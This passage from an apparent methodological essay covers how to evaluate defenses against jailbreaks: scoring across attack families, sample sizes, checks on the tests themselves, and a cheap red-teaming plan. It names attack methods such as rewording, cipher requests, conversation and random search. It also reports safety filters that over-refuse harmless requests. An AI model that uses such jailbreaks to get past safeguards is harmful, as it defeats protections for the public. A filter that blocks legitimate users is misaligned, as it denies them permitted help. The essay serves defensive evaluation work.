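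B remains the better choice until about 67% of attackers have $1,000. A can become the better choice at a lower share if those attackers also do more damage. With the original mix, A has the lower expected loss if a successful $1,000 attacker does more than about 39 times as much harm as a successful $10 attacker.

Publishing an attack can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If someone posts a successful attack on B that costs less than $10 to repeat, B's rate approaches 90% for anyone who uses it. B becomes worse than A once about 64% of the attackers with $10 use it. A quick patch limits the damage. If every attacker used the attack for 43 days, Verizon's median repair time for software flaws, and B then returned to normal, B's average rate over the year would be about 16%. An evaluation of B should therefore report how much a successful attack costs to repeat and how fast the developer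 can fix it.

Plotting the expected error against the share of attackers can also rule out a defense. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a graph for an undefended image model and two hardened ones. One of the hardened models was more accurate than the other on clean pictures and more robust than the undefended model, but it was not the best choice at any share of attackers.

### Combining the attack families

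A defense tested against several families has several curves, and people will want a single number. There are three common ways to get one at a given budget. Let $x_{if}$ be 1 if the defense holds in case $i$ against every attack in family $f$, and 0 if it fails. With $n$ cases and $m$ families,

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_i\sum_f x_{if}$$

$$\text{worst family} = \min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{if}$$

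$$\text{survives every attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_f x_{if}$$

These scores can rank two defenses differently:

| Share of requests that stay blocked | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 95% | 75% |
| Automated search | 95% | 75% |
| Conversation | 50% | 75% |
| **Average** | 80% | 75% |
| **Worst family** | 50% | 75% |
| **Survives every attack** | 50% | 25% |

Conversation breaks half of the requests under C, and rewording and search break only requests in that same half. Under D, each family breaks a different quarter of the requests, so only 25% withstand all three. C is better on average and against an attacker who tries all three families, but D is better against an attacker who uses only one, because that attacker can succeed on at most 25% of the requests.

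Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each case by its most successful attack, which gives the share of cases that survive every attack. This suits an attacker who keeps trying after one method fails. But trying every attack family takes more resources than trying one, so the evaluator has to count the total used. The score also can't rise when the evaluator adds a family, so it is comparable only between defenses tested on the same list. Averaging across attacks is worse because adding a weak attack that the defense easily blocks raises the score.

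Real results contain similar reversals. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared defenses on Google's Gemma-2 model against seven families of jailbreak. On average, the Surgical defense blocked 79.0% of attacks and InferAligner blocked 70.7%. Both did worst against requests written in cipher, where InferAligner blocked 24% and Surgical only 14%.

A defense's average block rate can also be much higher than its protection against someone who tries every attack family. Dang and colleagues' own defense, TERM, blocked an average of 97% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates of 11%, 3%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 0% for the seven families. Assuming every family used the same requests, TERM would block all seven attacks on 89% of requests if the failures overlapped completely and on 79% if they didn't overlap at all. Readers can't narrow this range using the published averages, so evaluators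 should release the result for each request.

### How many tests are enough?

If an attack fails in 100 independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the $3/n$ rule. At that rate, someone who made 50 tries would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tries are often not independent. Suppose the 100 tries are ten attempts at each of ten requests. If the ten attempts at a request always have the same result, the evaluator has really made only ten tests, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. Between these extremes, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

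$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of tries, $k$ is the number per request, and $\rho$ is the correlation between tries at the same request. With ten tries per request and a correlation of 0.5, 100 tries provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 15%. Adding requests is therefore usually more informative than adding tries at each request, though repeated tries are still needed to measure how much an attacker gains by persisting.

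Small samples make defenses hard to compare. Niloy and Rahaman tested four defenses on 20 prompts each. Adding a reminder to refuse harmful requests reduced successful attacks on Mistral-7B from 10 to 2. This is probably a real improvement, but the 95% confidence interval for the remaining success rate runs from about 1% to 32%. When the model paraphrased each prompt first, successes rose from 10 to 12, a difference that could easily be chance, as they acknowledge. Reliably distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes over 400 separate requests per defense.

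The worst-family score is especially sensitive to chance. If seven families each have a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests 20 requests per family, there is a 63% chance that at least one family will have a measured success rate of 20% or more. Testing the worst family again on new requests corrects for this.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion times. An attacker who searches for that failure may find it quickly, so even a large number of random tests can't replace a search.

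### Checking the test itself

An attack can fail because the defense is good or because the attack is badly set up. The simplest check is that more resources should never make an attacker less successful. An attacker with $1,000 can always run the $10 attack first, so if the measured success rate falls as the budget rises, there is a mistake in the evaluation. The gradient search that did worse than ten random rotations failed this check.

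Carlini and colleagues suggest several more:

- Double the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the original search was too short.
- Remove the limit on the size of the change. The attack should then succeed every time, because it can turn any picture into plain gray or into a picture of something else.
- Run the attack on a similar model without the defense. If it fails there too, the defense isn't what stopped it.
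- If the defense makes random choices, fix them. The attack should get easier.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes an active test. The evaluator creates a version of the problem in which a successful adversarial input is known to exist, then checks whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak, and its failure against the real defense is poor evidence that the defense works.

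Scoring errors can distort the measured success rate of attacks on chatbots. Niloy and Rahaman first used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. With this method, the attack success rate was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the program recognized only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 refusals by Llama-3.1-8B that contained curly ones as successful attacks. When a language model judged the answers instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The language model may also have overcounted successful attacks, since a non-expert who checked some of the answers found much lower rates of harm. Reading a hundred answers would probably have exposed the apostrophe problem in minutes.

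### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly secure, so an evaluation also has to measure how often a defense blocks legitimate users. Xin and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and gave both to six filters, without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
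| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general OpenAI model | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard had some of the best results against jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless request, so those results are not evidence of protection.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter with LlamaGuard's rates would flag about 60 harmless messages for each harmful one it caught. The filter should wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless messages in real traffic, because Xin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An evaluation needs both these lookalikes, to find where the filter goes wrong, and ordinary traffic, to estimate how many people it will annoy.

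The same filter can behave differently in different setups. LlamaGuard had the best balance in Xin and colleagues' test, but when Reš and colleagues used it on ordinary questions from Quora, the average helpfulness of the answers fell from 8.62 to 1.10 out of 10. They warn that their threshold and other implementation details may have caused the drop. Developers should therefore measure false refusals in the system they plan to release. If the threshold is adjustable, they should compare defenses at the same rate of false refusals, since almost any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything.

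### How recent evaluations measure up

Recent papers on language-model defenses usually test a wide range of attacks, but few that adapt to the defense. Reš and colleagues tested AlcaTRAz, which inserts punctuation into prompts to disrupt jailbreaks, on 33 models with 22 types of attack. They fixed all the attacks in advance, and they say that research on this kind of defense commonly omits adaptive attacks. Dang and colleagues also leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. These are reasonable tests of protection against people who copy old jailbreaks, but they provide almost no evidence about protection against people who adapt their attacks to the defense.

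AlcaTRAz's results suggest that an adaptive attack would start with random search. The defense made answers less severe for nearly every type of attack, but answers to an attack based on random search still had a median score of 8 out of 10, where 10 means full compliance. That attack was already the hardest to stop, and an attacker could run the search again with the defense in place.

The study also shows why an average severity score isn't enough. A rival defense, RA-LLM, lowered the average from 6.65 to 5.52, but the share of answers scoring 8 or more rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. That increase matters because an attacker wants just one complete answer.

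Image benchmarks such as ImageNet-UA are better at reserving attacks for testing, but they usually report an average, which can hide a complete failure against one family of attacks. Scoring each image by its most damaging attack, as Tramèr and Boneh do, is more informative, but it requires running every attack on the same images.

Official guidance covers the evaluation process better than it covers what to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps, in which developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether this is enough. The evidence can come from red-teaming, automated attacks or fixed tests, and the institute recommends that outsiders either gather it or review it. The first step and the reassessments are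 especially useful because they require developers to name the attacker and repeat the test when new jailbreaks appear. But a developer could follow all five steps and still report a single success rate for cheap and costly attacks combined.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, released as a second public draft in January 2025, treats chemical and biological misuse separately from cyber misuse. This makes sense because the same model can be well protected in one area and easy to break in another.

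In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues come closer to connecting attacker effort with risk. Their hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the estimate to model how much that effort would deter misuse. A success-against-budget curve would be a natural input to this model because it shows how many attackers succeed at each level of effort.

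Developers still have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, acknowledges this and recommends shared benchmarks, with reports on how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each version a company offers, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. If companies adopted these recommendations, customers could at least compare safeguards using the same measures.

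### What a small team should run first

Hardly anyone has the resources to test every attack family at every budget, with adaptive attacks and skilled people. Doing so would take months, and the defense might change before the evaluation was finished.

A small team can run only the most useful tests, which are also the cheapest. It could start with 100 harmful requests and send each one ten times unchanged, in ten rewordings, and inside 20 recently published jailbreaks. That makes 4,000 messages, or $80 at two cents each. To measure false refusals, it could also send 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and a sample of ordinary traffic. Scoring the answers costs extra, and someone should read at least 100 of them.

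If any of these attacks works well, the team should fix the problem before paying for more elaborate tests. The next test should be one automated attack that has to get past the complete system, including its filters. Xin and colleagues only had to change the stopping rule to do this. After that, a day with an experienced red-teamer is probably more useful than another set of fixed prompts. At half an hour per request, one person can attempt 16 requests in eight hours. If all 16 fail, the true success rate could still be 17%, so a day of red-teaming is much better for finding problems than for proving there are none.

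An equivalent evaluation would test an image classifier on clean pictures, ten random rotations and shifts of each, common corruptions and strong random noise, and then on one well-tuned gradient attack. A team that wants to test whether robustness transfers should leave at least one of these perturbations out of training.

The team should repeat the cheap tests after every change to the model or its filters, since a fix for one attack can undo protection against another. This plan is enough for a customer-service chatbot whose worst failure is embarrassing, but not for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Even one successful costly attack on such a model may be intolerable, so the developer has to pay for long adaptive attacks and outside experts, or keep the dangerous capability away from the public.
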